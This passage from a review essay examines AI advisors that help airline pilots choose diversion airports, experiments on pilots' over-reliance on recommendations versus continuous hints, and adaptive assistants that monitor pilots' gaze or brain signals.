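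However, the planner's recommendation was always the best option by its own scoring, so the study shows that pilots checked less but not whether they would have caught a bad recommendation. According to the paper's abstract, pilots accepted more recommendations as the explanations became fuller, but this effect was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. Pilots accepted most recommendations in every condition.

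### The German Aerospace Center's advisors

Since 2021, DLR has been developing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), which finds and rates airports during an emergency and also has a function for routine flight. In *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS*, Würfel and Flemisch (2024) explain that the system shows pilots selected information from its calculation rather than trying to teach them how its algorithm works. Pilots then use their own knowledge to work out why an airport rates well or badly.

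Seven airline pilots tried the system in five emergencies in an Airbus A321 simulator. They agreed that it helped them select a suitable airport and said it made them consider more options and factors. They also wanted it to show their "Plan B" options at the chosen airport and how much fuel they would have left on arrival.

Some of the system's explanations confused pilots. It used small green and red arrows to show how much importance it gave to each factor, but some pilots thought the arrows showed how conditions would change. A pilot who misread the crosswind arrow this way might expect the crosswind to ease when no such change was forecast. Some pilots also took red to mean that a value was outside the aircraft's limits, while others thought it meant only that the value was bad.

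There seems to be no published comparison yet of pilots' diversion decisions with and without the advisory system. Würfel and Flemisch left that comparison to later studies. Djartov and Würfel (2025), in *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, also reported that pilots liked the system, and planned studies with more participants. *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, an article in Military & Aerospace Electronics on the end of the four-year project behind the system, reports that pilots wanted to know its limitations as well as its reasons. The article also mentions a 25% increase in the traffic that teams could manage, but that result came from a separate system for air traffic controllers.

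One worry about such systems is that a model simple enough to explain might be less accurate. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* tested this with models that learned to predict which airport pilots would choose. The researchers surveyed professional pilots online and artificially expanded the data to 7,140 scenarios. A model of readable if-then rules predicted 86% of the choices, compared with 82% for a neural network whose reasoning is hard to inspect. A second rule-based model, with easier-to-read rules, predicted 78%.

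This suggests that designers may not have to give up much accuracy to get a readable model. But the models learned to match pilots' stated preferences, which are not always the safest choices. A model that copied the pilots in NASA's 2013 test might reproduce their preference for long runways in bad weather.

The NICo studies provide even less evidence about the quality of decisions. González Cabeza and colleagues had seven two-pilot crews use the tablet application in an A320 simulator, in a scenario where the flaps jammed shortly after take-off and bad weather affected several airports. The 12 pilots who completed the workload questionnaire rated their workload at 7.41 out of 100 on average. The researchers concluded that the application lowers workload, but no crew flew the same scenario without it. The score could be low because the failure was not urgent.

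The 14 pilots in Paul and colleagues' study took part by video call and could not operate the prototype themselves. They rated most of its features favourably but were less keen on a screen that compared airports with coloured bars. Four said the way the screen rescaled the bars made them harder to interpret.

| Study | Pilots | What it measured | Did it include wrong or incomplete advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
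| Layton and colleagues | 30 | Routes chosen, alternatives explored | Yes |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 27 | Handling of the aircraft in icing | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues | 12 | Airport rankings, trust, workload | Yes |
| Sadler and colleagues | 12 | Airports chosen, checking, trust | No |
| Würfel and Flemisch | 7 | Usability, understanding, opinion | No |
| González Cabeza and colleagues | 14 | Workload, opinion | No |
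| Paul and colleagues | 14 | Usability, opinion | No |

Evidence about how advisors affect pilots' decisions is scarcest for the newest systems. Studying usability first is reasonable, because a test of decisions would show little if pilots were misreading the arrows. But pilots can like an advisor, find it easy to use and still choose a worse airport because of it.

### Ways to reduce over-reliance

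Over-reliance means following a system's output when the user would have found it wrong or incomplete by checking it. Researchers have tried several remedies, mostly with people who are not pilots.

Explaining an AI's recommendation reduces overreliance in some studies but not in others. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that they reduced overreliance on difficult mazes, where checking the answer with the explanation was much easier than solving the maze unaided.

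An explanation is probably more useful if the pilot can check it quickly. A pilot can easily compare "Crosswind 28 knots, limit 33" with the airport's weather report, but "Best overall balance of risks" contains nothing to check. Neither explanation would reveal that the advisor had no data on hospitals, so it should also list relevant factors it has not considered.

Better evidence from pilots supports having an advisor state its confidence. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an icing aid that was sometimes wrong. Half knew only how reliable it was overall, while the other half saw its confidence in its current assessment. The second group had fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working.

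An advisor that recommends a diversion has to make clear what its confidence refers to. If it shows 95% for Alder, pilots need to know whether that is the chance of landing there or the chance that Alder is the best choice. Ho and colleagues had to explain to their pilots that a 34% chance of landing at the first attempt did not mean a 66% chance of crashing. A system that has no information about passengers also cannot lower its confidence because one of them is sick.

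A third remedy is to show the advice only after the user has decided. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. In the study, 199 online participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is another reason not to judge an advisor by how much its users like it.

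Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with that advice, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

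Suppose a pilot alone picks the best airport 80% of the time, an advisor does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right 72% of the time. In another 26% of cases exactly one will be right, and in about 69% of those cases it will be the advisor. A pilot who always keeps their first answer gains nothing from the advice. One who chooses correctly in all of those cases is right 98% of the time overall. To do better than following the advisor every time, the pilot has to choose correctly in more than 69% of them.

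Deciding first therefore helps only if pilots then examine the disagreement properly. In the heart attack example, the advisor could prompt the captain to name an airport and the main reason for choosing it. If the captain answers "Birch, because of the hospital", the advisor can show that it ranked Alder first because the flight is shorter, and that it has no information about hospitals. The captain can then see exactly where the two answers differ.

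Like the open question about the fuel leak, this order is wrong for urgent problems and may irritate pilots. Paul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues in which pilots resisted overt attempts to adjust their trust in a system while they were making a decision.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how well it works for airline pilots to choose a diversion before seeing a recommendation. Researchers could test this with a scenario like Layton and colleagues' third case, showing half of the pilots a flawed recommendation at the start and the rest the same recommendation after they have made a provisional decision.

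## Advisors that inform the pilot throughout the flight

With continuous support, the advisor points out relevant facts about the surrounding airports, such as a closed runway or a strong crosswind, throughout the flight, even before anything has gone wrong. The pilot still comes up with the options and chooses between them. This gives pilots help while they are working out their answer, which they don't get when they must name an airport before seeing a recommendation.

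### Having a plan ready

Pilots already keep track of places to land. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that pilots consider it good practice to have a valid "plan B" at all times, and that some airlines require it. But collecting the information takes a long time. *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues) quotes a pilot who has to print weather reports on tiny slips of paper and open the approach charts one by one.

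With continuous support, a tablet would list the nearby airports in one table and mark any value that needs attention. Suppose a pilot plans to use Alder airport if an urgent landing is needed, but the table marks its runway as icy, so the pilot chooses Birch airport instead. When a passenger collapses 20 minutes later, the pilot only has to check that Birch is still open and has a suitable hospital nearby.

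In forward reasoning, a pilot starts from the facts, works out the options and then chooses. In backward reasoning, the pilot starts from a proposed answer and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. Both can lead to the right airport, but the difference matters most when the advisor lacks an important fact. A pilot who has to ask what matters on that flight may think of that fact, whereas a pilot checking a recommendation will tend to check the factors the advisor displays.

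Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, which left Crete for Hanover in 2000, shows why it might help for an advisor to start early. The landing gear did not fully retract after take-off, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. A table showing the expected fuel at Vienna shrinking would have given the crew repeated reasons to reconsider. The table would have needed to allow for the extra drag, and one of the pilots Storath and colleagues interviewed insisted on that kind of recalculation after a fault.

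### From interviews to a prototype

The idea grew out of interviews with four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots who had flown fighters. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reported that the pilots wanted an AI to explain itself, but worried more about whether it could handle a complicated situation. If it couldn't, they might have to dismiss useless alerts or type in information just when they were busiest. They also wanted to keep their authority. One had objected to a design that would have stopped an aircraft from entering a forbidden area, because a mission might require entering it. He thought the system should only alert the pilot.

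Storath and colleagues then built two mock-ups for a flight on which a passenger has a heart attack. One, called Global Suggestions, ranked the airports by criteria the pilot set. The other, called Local Hints, showed about 20 facts for each airport but did not rank the airports. It put a warning icon beside each fact that needed attention, and the pilot could tap the icon to read the reason for it. The hints changed with the type of emergency the pilot entered. For a heart attack, the mock-up warned if an airport's rescue helicopter was likely to be unavailable, but played down heavy traffic because a crew can declare an emergency.

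In the first round, three pilots tried to imagine using these mock-ups. Zhang and colleagues reported on eight pilots in 2023, probably including those three. Seven of the eight said such a tool would help most by making relevant information readily available.

The pilots also wanted to use the tool on ordinary flights. One had made four or five diversions in twelve years and doubted that pilots would be open to a system they first used in an emergency. If he flew about 25 times a month, like the short-haul pilots Ebbatson tested, he diverted about once every 800 flights. A tool used on every flight would be familiar by the time he had to divert, but it would also show him hints on the other 799 or so, and he might well learn to ignore them. Another pilot warned of complacency and wanted pilots to "still need to think along".

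These pilots watched demonstrations by video call and said what they thought they would do. To find out whether hints change decisions, researchers had to give pilots a problem to solve.

### Four versions of one tool

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines for *Beyond Recommendations*. Thirty were first officers, and the group's median experience was 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot worked alone at a desktop Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside it, and thought aloud while choosing where to divert, but did not have to fly there.

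Every pilot had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runways, flying time and fuel on arrival. The researchers assigned eight pilots to each of four versions:

| Version | In normal flight | After the problem begins |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No tool | Plain table |
| Recommendations | No tool | Table ranked by the system, with up to three airports recommended and problems in yellow or red |
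| Continuous support | Table with problems in yellow or red | The same table, with the colours adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | Table with problems in yellow or red | Table with recommendations, as in the second version |

The adjustment matters because a fact that is harmless in one situation can be serious in another. For example, the table would leave a 16-knot crosswind unmarked in normal flight but highlight it after an engine failure.

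The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, without machine learning. It penalised an airport more for falling short on a criterion than it rewarded one for exceeding it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the formula has so many criteria that pilots would find it about as hard to follow as a neural network. That seems fair for a test of how pilots respond to a recommendation, although the test doesn't cover the strange errors a learned model might make.

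All the pilots faced the same three problems in the same order. First, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London. The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. The researchers designed this problem to be easy so that pilots would begin to trust the system.

In the next problem, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. The researchers expected pilots to resist this because four other pilots, in an earlier discussion group, had preferred Faro or Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the plain table. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but decided that saving about ten minutes mattered more. Since nearly everyone agreed, these two problems reveal little about over-reliance.

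### When Hamburg closed

The third problem came from a real diversion that a pilot had described in an earlier interview. About an hour before a flight from Egypt was due to land in Hamburg, a power cut closed the airport. The system recommended Hanover, which was the usual alternative, had good weather and offered passengers an easy journey to Hamburg. However, the system had no data on traffic, and many of the other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which filled up in the real event.

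A pilot reasoning forward might ask who else the closure affects, realise that everyone will head for Hanover, and look at Berlin or Leipzig, which are on the way. A pilot reasoning backward starts with Hanover and checks the runway, weather and fuel in the table, all of which look fine.

The pilot in the real diversion landed on the way because he feared he might have to circle at Hanover until he had too little fuel to go anywhere else.

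Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-relying if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. The researchers told any pilot who brought up traffic that Hanover was running out of space, so only pilots who never thought about traffic went there. The last column below shows how many pilots gave traffic as a reason for avoiding Hanover.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
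|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Six of the eight pilots given recommendations overlooked the traffic, even though the researchers had told all the pilots that the AI did not consider anything missing from the table. A general warning about a system's limits evidently doesn't make people think of the specific fact that is missing.

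All eight of these pilots also considered airports they had come up with themselves, mostly by asking what their airline preferred or looking for familiar names, so they did more than accept the first answer. Layton and colleagues had seen something similar 30 years earlier, when pilots explored other routes and then returned to the computer's proposal. In the Hamburg problem, the airline's answer may have made this more likely, since it named Hanover as well as Berlin and Düsseldorf. But pilots in every group could get that answer, and only one baseline pilot chose Hanover.

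Both pilots in the recommendations group who thought of traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside. We would expect this if forward reasoning helps pilots notice missing facts. But there were only three such pilots, and the more independent pilots might also have thought of traffic with any version.

### Red marks on a usable runway

Four pilots with continuous support also chose Hanover without seeing a recommendation, probably because the system used red to mark slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports. Braking conditions on these runways were "medium to good". Pilots with the plain table briefly mentioned the wet runways as no problem, or didn't mention them at all. Many of those with coloured tables agreed that the braking was good enough but found the red hard to ignore. One said it had led him to look at Hanover.

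Pilots have good reason to respond to colour. One pilot interviewed in 2021 said he checks that the hydraulic pressure is in the green range rather than reading the exact value. This saves effort when the colours mark real limits of the aircraft. In the Hamburg problem, red meant only that a value missed a criterion the researchers had set, but pilots could not easily stop responding to it.

Unmarked values can mislead pilots too. Some pilots looked for airports without highlights, and others thought a lack of highlights confirmed a choice they had already made. Hanover's row looked free of problems partly because the table had no column for traffic. A system that only points out facts can therefore influence a decision through what it marks and what it leaves out.

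Designers can fix this particular omission. The earlier Local Hints mock-up warned about heavy traffic and showed average waiting times, but traffic was left out of the 2024 version to create a blind spot. Designers can also use red more sparingly. But as with the missing hospital at Alder, they can't foresee every gap.

### What eight pilots per group can show

Of the three comparisons with baseline, only the one for recommendations was statistically significant. If recommendations had no effect, a rise from one pilot in eight to six in eight would happen by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.02, using a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups). The p-values were 0.14 for continuous support and 0.28 for both combined. The researchers did not correct for making three comparisons, and the simplest correction would triple the p-value for recommendations to 0.06.

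The experiment doesn't establish that continuous support causes less over-reliance than recommendations do. Comparing those two groups directly with the same test gives a p-value of about 0.30 for six pilots against four, and 0.16 for six against the three who had both. Researchers would need about 50 pilots in each group to have a good chance of confirming a true difference as large as 75% against 50%.

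The effect of hints also depended on what they were added to. Adding them to recommendations reduced the number of over-relying pilots from six to three, but adding them to a plain table raised it from one to four. Neither change is significant. If both changes are real, continuous support can make a recommender safer, but an airline without a recommender would do better in this situation with an uncoloured table.

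The last column of the results shows, however, that two of the seven baseline pilots who avoided Hanover did so without mentioning traffic. They may have avoided it mostly by luck, because Berlin was closer and happened to be a good choice. Five pilots thought of the missing fact with the baseline, the same number as with the combined version. Even the gap between the baseline's five and the recommendation group's two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

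I think the recommendations probably made pilots less likely to look beyond the table, since both counts suggest this and earlier experiments found similar effects. The evidence that continuous support prevents this is much weaker.

Continuous support starts earlier than recommendations and, unlike them, doesn't propose an answer. The experiment can't show which of these differences would have caused any benefit, because the only pilots who first saw coloured hints after the problem began also saw recommendations. A pilot might gain from becoming familiar with the table in advance, whatever it later shows.

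The consequences of choosing Hanover on a real flight are also uncertain. In a two-pilot crew, the other pilot might mention the traffic, and a controller would probably raise it when the crew asked to divert. The crew might then lose only a few minutes.

### Faster decisions, mostly

In the engine-failure problem, all three versions with AI led to quicker decisions than the plain table:

| Version | Average time saved compared with baseline | p-value |
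|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 85 seconds | 0.066 |
| Continuous support | 99 seconds | 0.025 |
| Both | 119 seconds | 0.006 |

The first of these savings is not significant at the usual 5% level. The three versions also did not differ significantly from one another, although Zhang and colleagues had expected recommendations to be faster than hints. One pilot suggested that this was because people tend to question the computer and also want to decide for themselves, and doing both takes time.

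In the heart-attack problem, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone. The researchers call this difference significant, but only by a 10% standard (p = 0.073). They plausibly explain it by pilots having less to check. Several pilots had already picked Casablanca during normal flight as the place to go in an urgent emergency, and six of the eight with both kinds of help then treated the recommendation as confirmation of their own choice. Pilots with the plain table decided about as fast as those with either recommendations or continuous support alone, because pilots in a hurry just looked at the nearest airport.

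The versions did not differ significantly when Hamburg closed (p = 0.66). Pilots were not in a hurry and took time to compare airports whichever version they had. Those who had prepared during normal flight had mostly thought about where to land quickly, but they now needed an airport near Hamburg.

The engine failure also interrupted pilots' plans. They spent several minutes dealing with it before they turned to the diversion, and by then the aircraft had moved, so they had to look at the airports again. A plan made in advance seems to help most when the emergency resembles the one the pilot imagined and they make the decision immediately.

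Timing started when the pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so these times exclude any time that pilots with continuous support had already spent studying the table. This is a reasonable measure for an emergency, because pilots have more time to spare during a quiet cruise than after an engine failure. But the experiment doesn't show that continuous support reduces the total work.

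The study also doesn't show how the support affects pilots' attention. Each problem began a couple of minutes into the simulation, but on a real flight, pilots might look at the table for hours without needing it. They could start to ignore it, or spend too long looking at the tablet when they should be watching the airspeed. The researchers didn't measure whether using the tool for months would change how well pilots find and judge airports themselves.

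### What the pilots wanted

Pilots valued the table more than the AI. Thirty of the 32 said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of a large amount of information, which even the baseline version provided. Several compared the table to one that some crews fill in by hand when working through FORDEC. However, six pilots found so much information overwhelming, and some wanted the AI to reduce it, for instance by hiding very poor options or mentioning the weather only when something was unusual.

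Seventeen of the pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All of the pilots accepted the coloured hints, and one said he felt he was using the system, "not that the system is using me". Given the effect of the red marks in the Hamburg problem, acceptance is a poor guide here. Pilots may be less guarded against a hint because it doesn't look like advice.

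The pilots' questions were mostly about what the numbers included. Seventeen asked questions such as whether the flying time allowed for the approach, or whether the stopping distance allowed for a technical failure. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. Designers who focus on explaining the algorithm may be answering a question that few pilots have. In 2022, one pilot similarly asked Storath and colleagues for a link from each claim to the original document.

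Pilots also proposed other ways to divide the work:

- The system could mark each airport as suitable or unsuitable without picking one.
- Pilots could set their own criteria before they see a recommendation, and the system could suggest any they had forgotten.
- It could show its recommendation only after the pilot had decided.
- The table could have an empty column for whatever the system leaves out.

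The empty column is a modest idea, but it addresses the Hanover problem more directly than a better explanation would, because pilots must ask what is missing to decide what belongs in it.

One pilot wanted the system to stick to hard facts such as wind and fuel, and leave matters such as the airline's preferences to the crew. Another wanted it to judge when an emergency was serious enough to justify breaking a limit. One fixed tool can't satisfy both pilots, and Zhang and colleagues recommend giving pilots more control over it. Five of the 32 pilots specifically valued being able to edit the criteria. One tried to adjust them until the system's output matched his choice, failed, and then reconsidered that choice.

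The researchers conclude that designers should first find out which part of a decision people struggle with. For diversions, that part is gathering information. They argue that a recommendation can still be useful at the end, to confirm or challenge what the pilot has already worked out.

### The German Aerospace Center's version for routine flight

The Intelligent Pilot Advisory System also has a function for routine flights. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) gives two practical reasons for it: airlines may not want to pay for a system they use only in rare emergencies, and pilots need experience with a system to judge how far to trust it.

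The display shows the route as a timeline, with messages at the points where something may affect the flight, such as icing or a runway closure at the destination. A separate page rates the three nearest airports using the same colours as the emergency function. This is close to continuous support, but the system also gives pilots instructions, such as to change speed in turbulence. A pilot who follows such advice for hours might reason backward from it just as much as one who sees a recommendation only in an emergency.

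Ternus tested the function with 18 pilots in an A320-family simulator. In one flight, the crosswind at Munich rose until it exceeded the airline's limit. In the other, snow closed one of Munich's runways and then threatened the second. In response to the crosswind, most of the pilots stayed on course and prepared for a possible diversion, though three decided to divert. The pilots received the snow warning while still over Spain, and they likewise prepared and continued. Early information should prompt this kind of preparation, but the study had no group without the system, so ordinary weather reports might have had the same effect.

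Sixteen of the 18 said they would like to use the system regularly. It scored about 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 is average.

Some pilots in the test missed new messages even though a pop-up appeared and the number on an icon changed. Others found the pop-ups distracting. Most thought they didn't need to be told about air taxis flying far below. Eight pilots wanted a sound only for warnings, six wanted one for warnings and less serious notifications, one wanted one for everything, and three wanted none. A pilot who is reprogramming the flight computer may miss a message that is unobtrusive enough not to interrupt the work.

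Half of the pilots could open extra pages showing the reasons for a message, the source of the data and the system's confidence. Their overall trust was not significantly higher than the other half's. They felt better informed about how far to trust the system (3.8 out of 5 against 2.7), but only in the second flight, and this was one significant answer among dozens of questions. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) likewise reports that more transparency did not necessarily raise trust but helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate, though it may be a new account of the same test.

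Ternus's test can't show whether pilots would catch a mistake by the system, even if they felt able to judge it. Ternus wrote the messages by hand with help from experts, apparently without planting any false ones, and relied on pilots' own reports for every measurement.

### Newer trials

No replication of the 2024 experiment seems to have been published. DLR (2025) reported positive feedback from pilots who tried a related tool, its Virtual Co-Pilot app, which helps them choose an alternative airport.

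The closest successor may be AIR-DA, a digital assistant for all phases of flight that Collins Aerospace developed with Boeing in the European research project JARVIS. According to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from the EU's research information service CORDIS, 21 commercial pilots tested it in a simulator in October 2025. The researchers wanted to know how much pilots need to understand about the AI to trust it, and how the assistant affects situation awareness and workload. The findings on situation awareness and workload would help fill the gap that the 2024 experiment left on attention. Researchers would also need to test a case like the Hamburg closure, with an important fact missing from the display, to learn whether pilots still notice information the assistant lacks.

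## Assistants that track the pilot and share out tasks

An advisor with only flight data can't detect whether the pilot has read its last message or is too busy to look. Some researchers want the system to monitor the pilot as well. It could then show an overloaded pilot less information or prompt one who has stopped checking the airspeed. It could also move tasks between the pilot and the automation, and taking over tasks would make it an AI co-pilot.

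### How the loop works

Suppose a controller changes the runway during a descent, and the pilot starts reprogramming the flight computer. An adaptive assistant would go through four steps:

1. It measures the pilot. A camera can follow the eyes, and sensors on the head or body can pick up brain or heart signals. Software can also log control inputs and missed radio calls.
2. It estimates the pilot's state by comparing these measurements with what is normal. Here it might conclude that the pilot is overloaded, or has not looked at the airspeed for 30 seconds.
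3. It changes the help. It might hold back a minor weather message, say "check speed", or offer to enter the new runway itself.
4. It measures again to see whether the change worked, and withdraws the help or hands the task back once the pilot has time.

*A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, a review of the field, describes laboratory studies in which measurements of air traffic controllers' mental state triggered different levels of assistance. The controllers performed better with this adaptive help than in the other conditions.

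### Where it goes wrong

Measurements from the body are noisy and often late. In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) could not use some of the brain recordings from two of their eight pilots, even though the pilots were sitting in a laboratory. Their software analysed brain signals in ten-second stretches. An aircraft descending as fast as Asiana flight 214 loses 200 feet in ten seconds, and that flight's crew recognised their problem at about 200 feet.

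A clean signal can still be ambiguous. A racing heart could mean overload, fear or too much coffee. Gaze is easier to interpret, but the 747-400 pilots in Sarter and colleagues' simulator study sometimes looked at a mode label without working out what the mode would do, which an eye tracker would have recorded as a successful check.

The software also needs a baseline of normal behavior for each pilot and role. *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers could distinguish the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring by gaze alone. If an assistant used the pilot flying's scan as the standard for both pilots, it would flag a pilot monitoring who was doing the job properly.

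Even a correct estimate of someone's state is useful only if it predicts how they will perform. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* that little research has tested whether such estimates do. Researchers know much more about how different kinds of automation affect people on average than about whether a rise in one person's workload or fatigue predicts a slow takeover.

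Changing how much the assistant does during a flight can also cause problems. A pilot is most likely to need a task taken away during a busy descent, which is also when an offer of help is most disruptive. Asking for permission gives an overloaded pilot another decision to make, but if the assistant takes over a task without asking, the pilot may not notice. Pilots already miss mode changes that the autopilot makes by itself, and an automatic change in the division of work could confuse them in the same way.

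### Giving a task back for ten minutes

In the best-known test of adaptive task sharing, *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) examined whether people would monitor automation better if they occasionally did its job. The test used no body sensors. As in the 1993 experiment, participants did two manual tasks while automation handled the gauges, this time for three half-hour sessions. For the first 40 minutes, participants detected the automation's failures poorly.

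The researchers then treated the groups differently for ten minutes:

- One group took over the gauges regardless of how well they had been monitoring. The researchers called this "model-based" allocation.
- In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over.
- In the control groups, the automation kept the task throughout.

Both groups that had received manual control of the gauges detected significantly more automation failures after the gauges were automated again. The improvement appeared in the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment, so it was not just a result of participants watching the gauges closely while they were responsible for them.

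The first group's result suggests that a timetable could provide much of the benefit of an expensive monitoring system. Measuring performance could still avoid interrupting people who are already attentive. But Parasuraman and colleagues could score people's monitoring because the automation in their experiment failed often. Airliner automation seldom fails, so an assistant would have to judge the pilot from something else, such as gaze, or show the pilot fake failures.

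It is also unclear how often a pilot would need to take back a task. A later dissertation, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, set out to examine repeated five-minute periods of manual control separated by about 20 minutes of automation. On that schedule, a pilot would spend about a fifth of the time doing the task by hand. Pilots might welcome that on an overnight flight but not during a busy approach.

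Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 1996 experiment with airline pilots. It would need a different task, because crews can't usually hand-fly in cruise. An assistant could instead prompt the kind of active monitoring that Casner and colleagues wanted to study, such as calculating the fuel on arrival. However, nobody seems to have shown that this makes pilots better at catching the computer's mistakes.

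### Eight pilots and a preflight checklist

Wen and colleagues built a more ambitious loop for a virtual-reality cockpit of a Black Hawk helicopter. Sensors on the pilot's forehead used near-infrared light to detect changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Software used these changes to label the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or "optimal". A language model then chose how to present the next step of the checklist.

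An overloaded pilot might see only a ghostly image of a hand pointing at the right switch. An underloaded pilot might also get spoken instructions and extra text, on the theory that more information would hold their interest.

The eight licensed pilots included five recreational pilots and one Black Hawk pilot. They worked through nine procedures in each of three conditions. One condition offered only the paper checklist, one added guidance in a randomly chosen form, and one adapted the guidance to the pilot. An alarm alerted pilots to errors in every condition. The random condition helps separate the benefit of measuring the brain from the benefit of getting any guidance at all.

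| Outcome | Adaptive compared with paper checklist | Adaptive compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory labelled optimal | More often (odds about 2 times as high) | More often (about 4 times) |
| Attention labelled optimal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception labelled optimal | More often (about 4 times) | Less often (about a third lower) |
| Errors | About 55% more | No significant difference |
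| Time to finish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the paper's analysis, pilots tended to finish faster with adaptive guidance than with the checklist, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). The analysis therefore does not establish that the system reduced completion times, although this claim appears in the abstract and in a review by Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*.

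The increase in errors was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Wen and colleagues suspect that pilots became complacent and followed the tips instead of concentrating on the checklist. One pilot's complaint about the paper version fits this explanation: "I had to constantly check things myself, which slowed me down."

If they are right, the sensor readings were misleadingly favourable. The sensors labelled pilots' working memory optimal more often in the condition where the pilots made more mistakes. A comfortable pilot and an attentive pilot may produce similar readings, and an assistant that aims for comfort could make complacency worse.

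The brain results are also less certain than they look. The software updated its labels ten times a second, so neighbouring labels came from almost the same data. Thousands of labels from a handful of pilots carry much less information than the same number from different people. The language model also confused attention problems with perception problems. A better model might have chosen better guidance, but this experiment gives no evidence that adapting to brain signals reduced errors.

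### Prompts based on gaze

*Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA)* (Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2020) describes a simpler system, which compares a pilot's gaze with recordings of 16 experienced airline pilots during approach and landing. If the pilot goes unusually long without looking at an instrument, a voice gives a prompt such as "check speed".

Five professional pilots tried it in an Airbus A320 simulator. According to Causse and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop the system, the prompts made pilots look more at the relevant instruments. In the easier scenarios, pilots had a slightly higher workload and strayed further from the correct speed. In harder scenarios, they tended to hold the heading more accurately and had better situation awareness. These differences may not be reliable, because only five pilots took part.

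How often people look at a dial is a weak measure of success when a voice prompts them to look at it. Errors in speed and heading matter more, and those results were mixed.

FETA also gave unnecessary alerts. A pilot who hasn't looked at the airspeed for a while may have been busy with something more important, and a prompt is of little use if the speed is correct and steady. Causse and colleagues report that Schwerd and Schulte (2024) substantially reduced unnecessary alerts by taking the aircraft's flight data into account. FETA's spoken alerts could also sound while a controller was speaking.

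HARVIS, another assistant in the review, combines the two sources in this way. It prompts the pilot when they have neglected an instrument that shows an abnormal value. It also suggests abandoning an approach if the aircraft strays too far from the expected speed or path. Seven professional pilots made more accurate and timely decisions about abandoning the approach with HARVIS than without it, although their overall workload did not fall significantly. This is the most encouraging result from these small trials because it concerns an important decision. But the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from tracking the pilot's eyes and how much came from a suggestion based on the aircraft's path.

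*Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin et al., 2023) describes Air-Guardian, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that compares two maps of attention. One shows where the pilot is looking, and the other shows which parts of the camera image most influenced a neural network that can fly the aircraft. The pilot keeps control when the maps agree, but Air-Guardian can take control when they differ enough.

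That makes the system an AI co-pilot. But a mismatch between the pilot's gaze and the network's map doesn't necessarily mean that Air-Guardian should intervene. The pilot may be looking at another aircraft that the network has overlooked. The map also shows only what influenced the network's output, which may not be what the pilot should look at. Yin and colleagues tested Air-Guardian with a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a small four-rotor drone. There seems to be no published test with airline crews, who would also have to notice when control had passed between them and the system.

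### DARWIN and AIR-DA

The European project DARWIN is developing assistants for flights, or parts of flights, with one pilot. DLR (2025) tested the project's "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots in a simulator. The display lists the tasks that need doing and shows whether the pilot or the automation should do each one. The allocation can depend partly on the pilot's current performance, and the pilot can change it.

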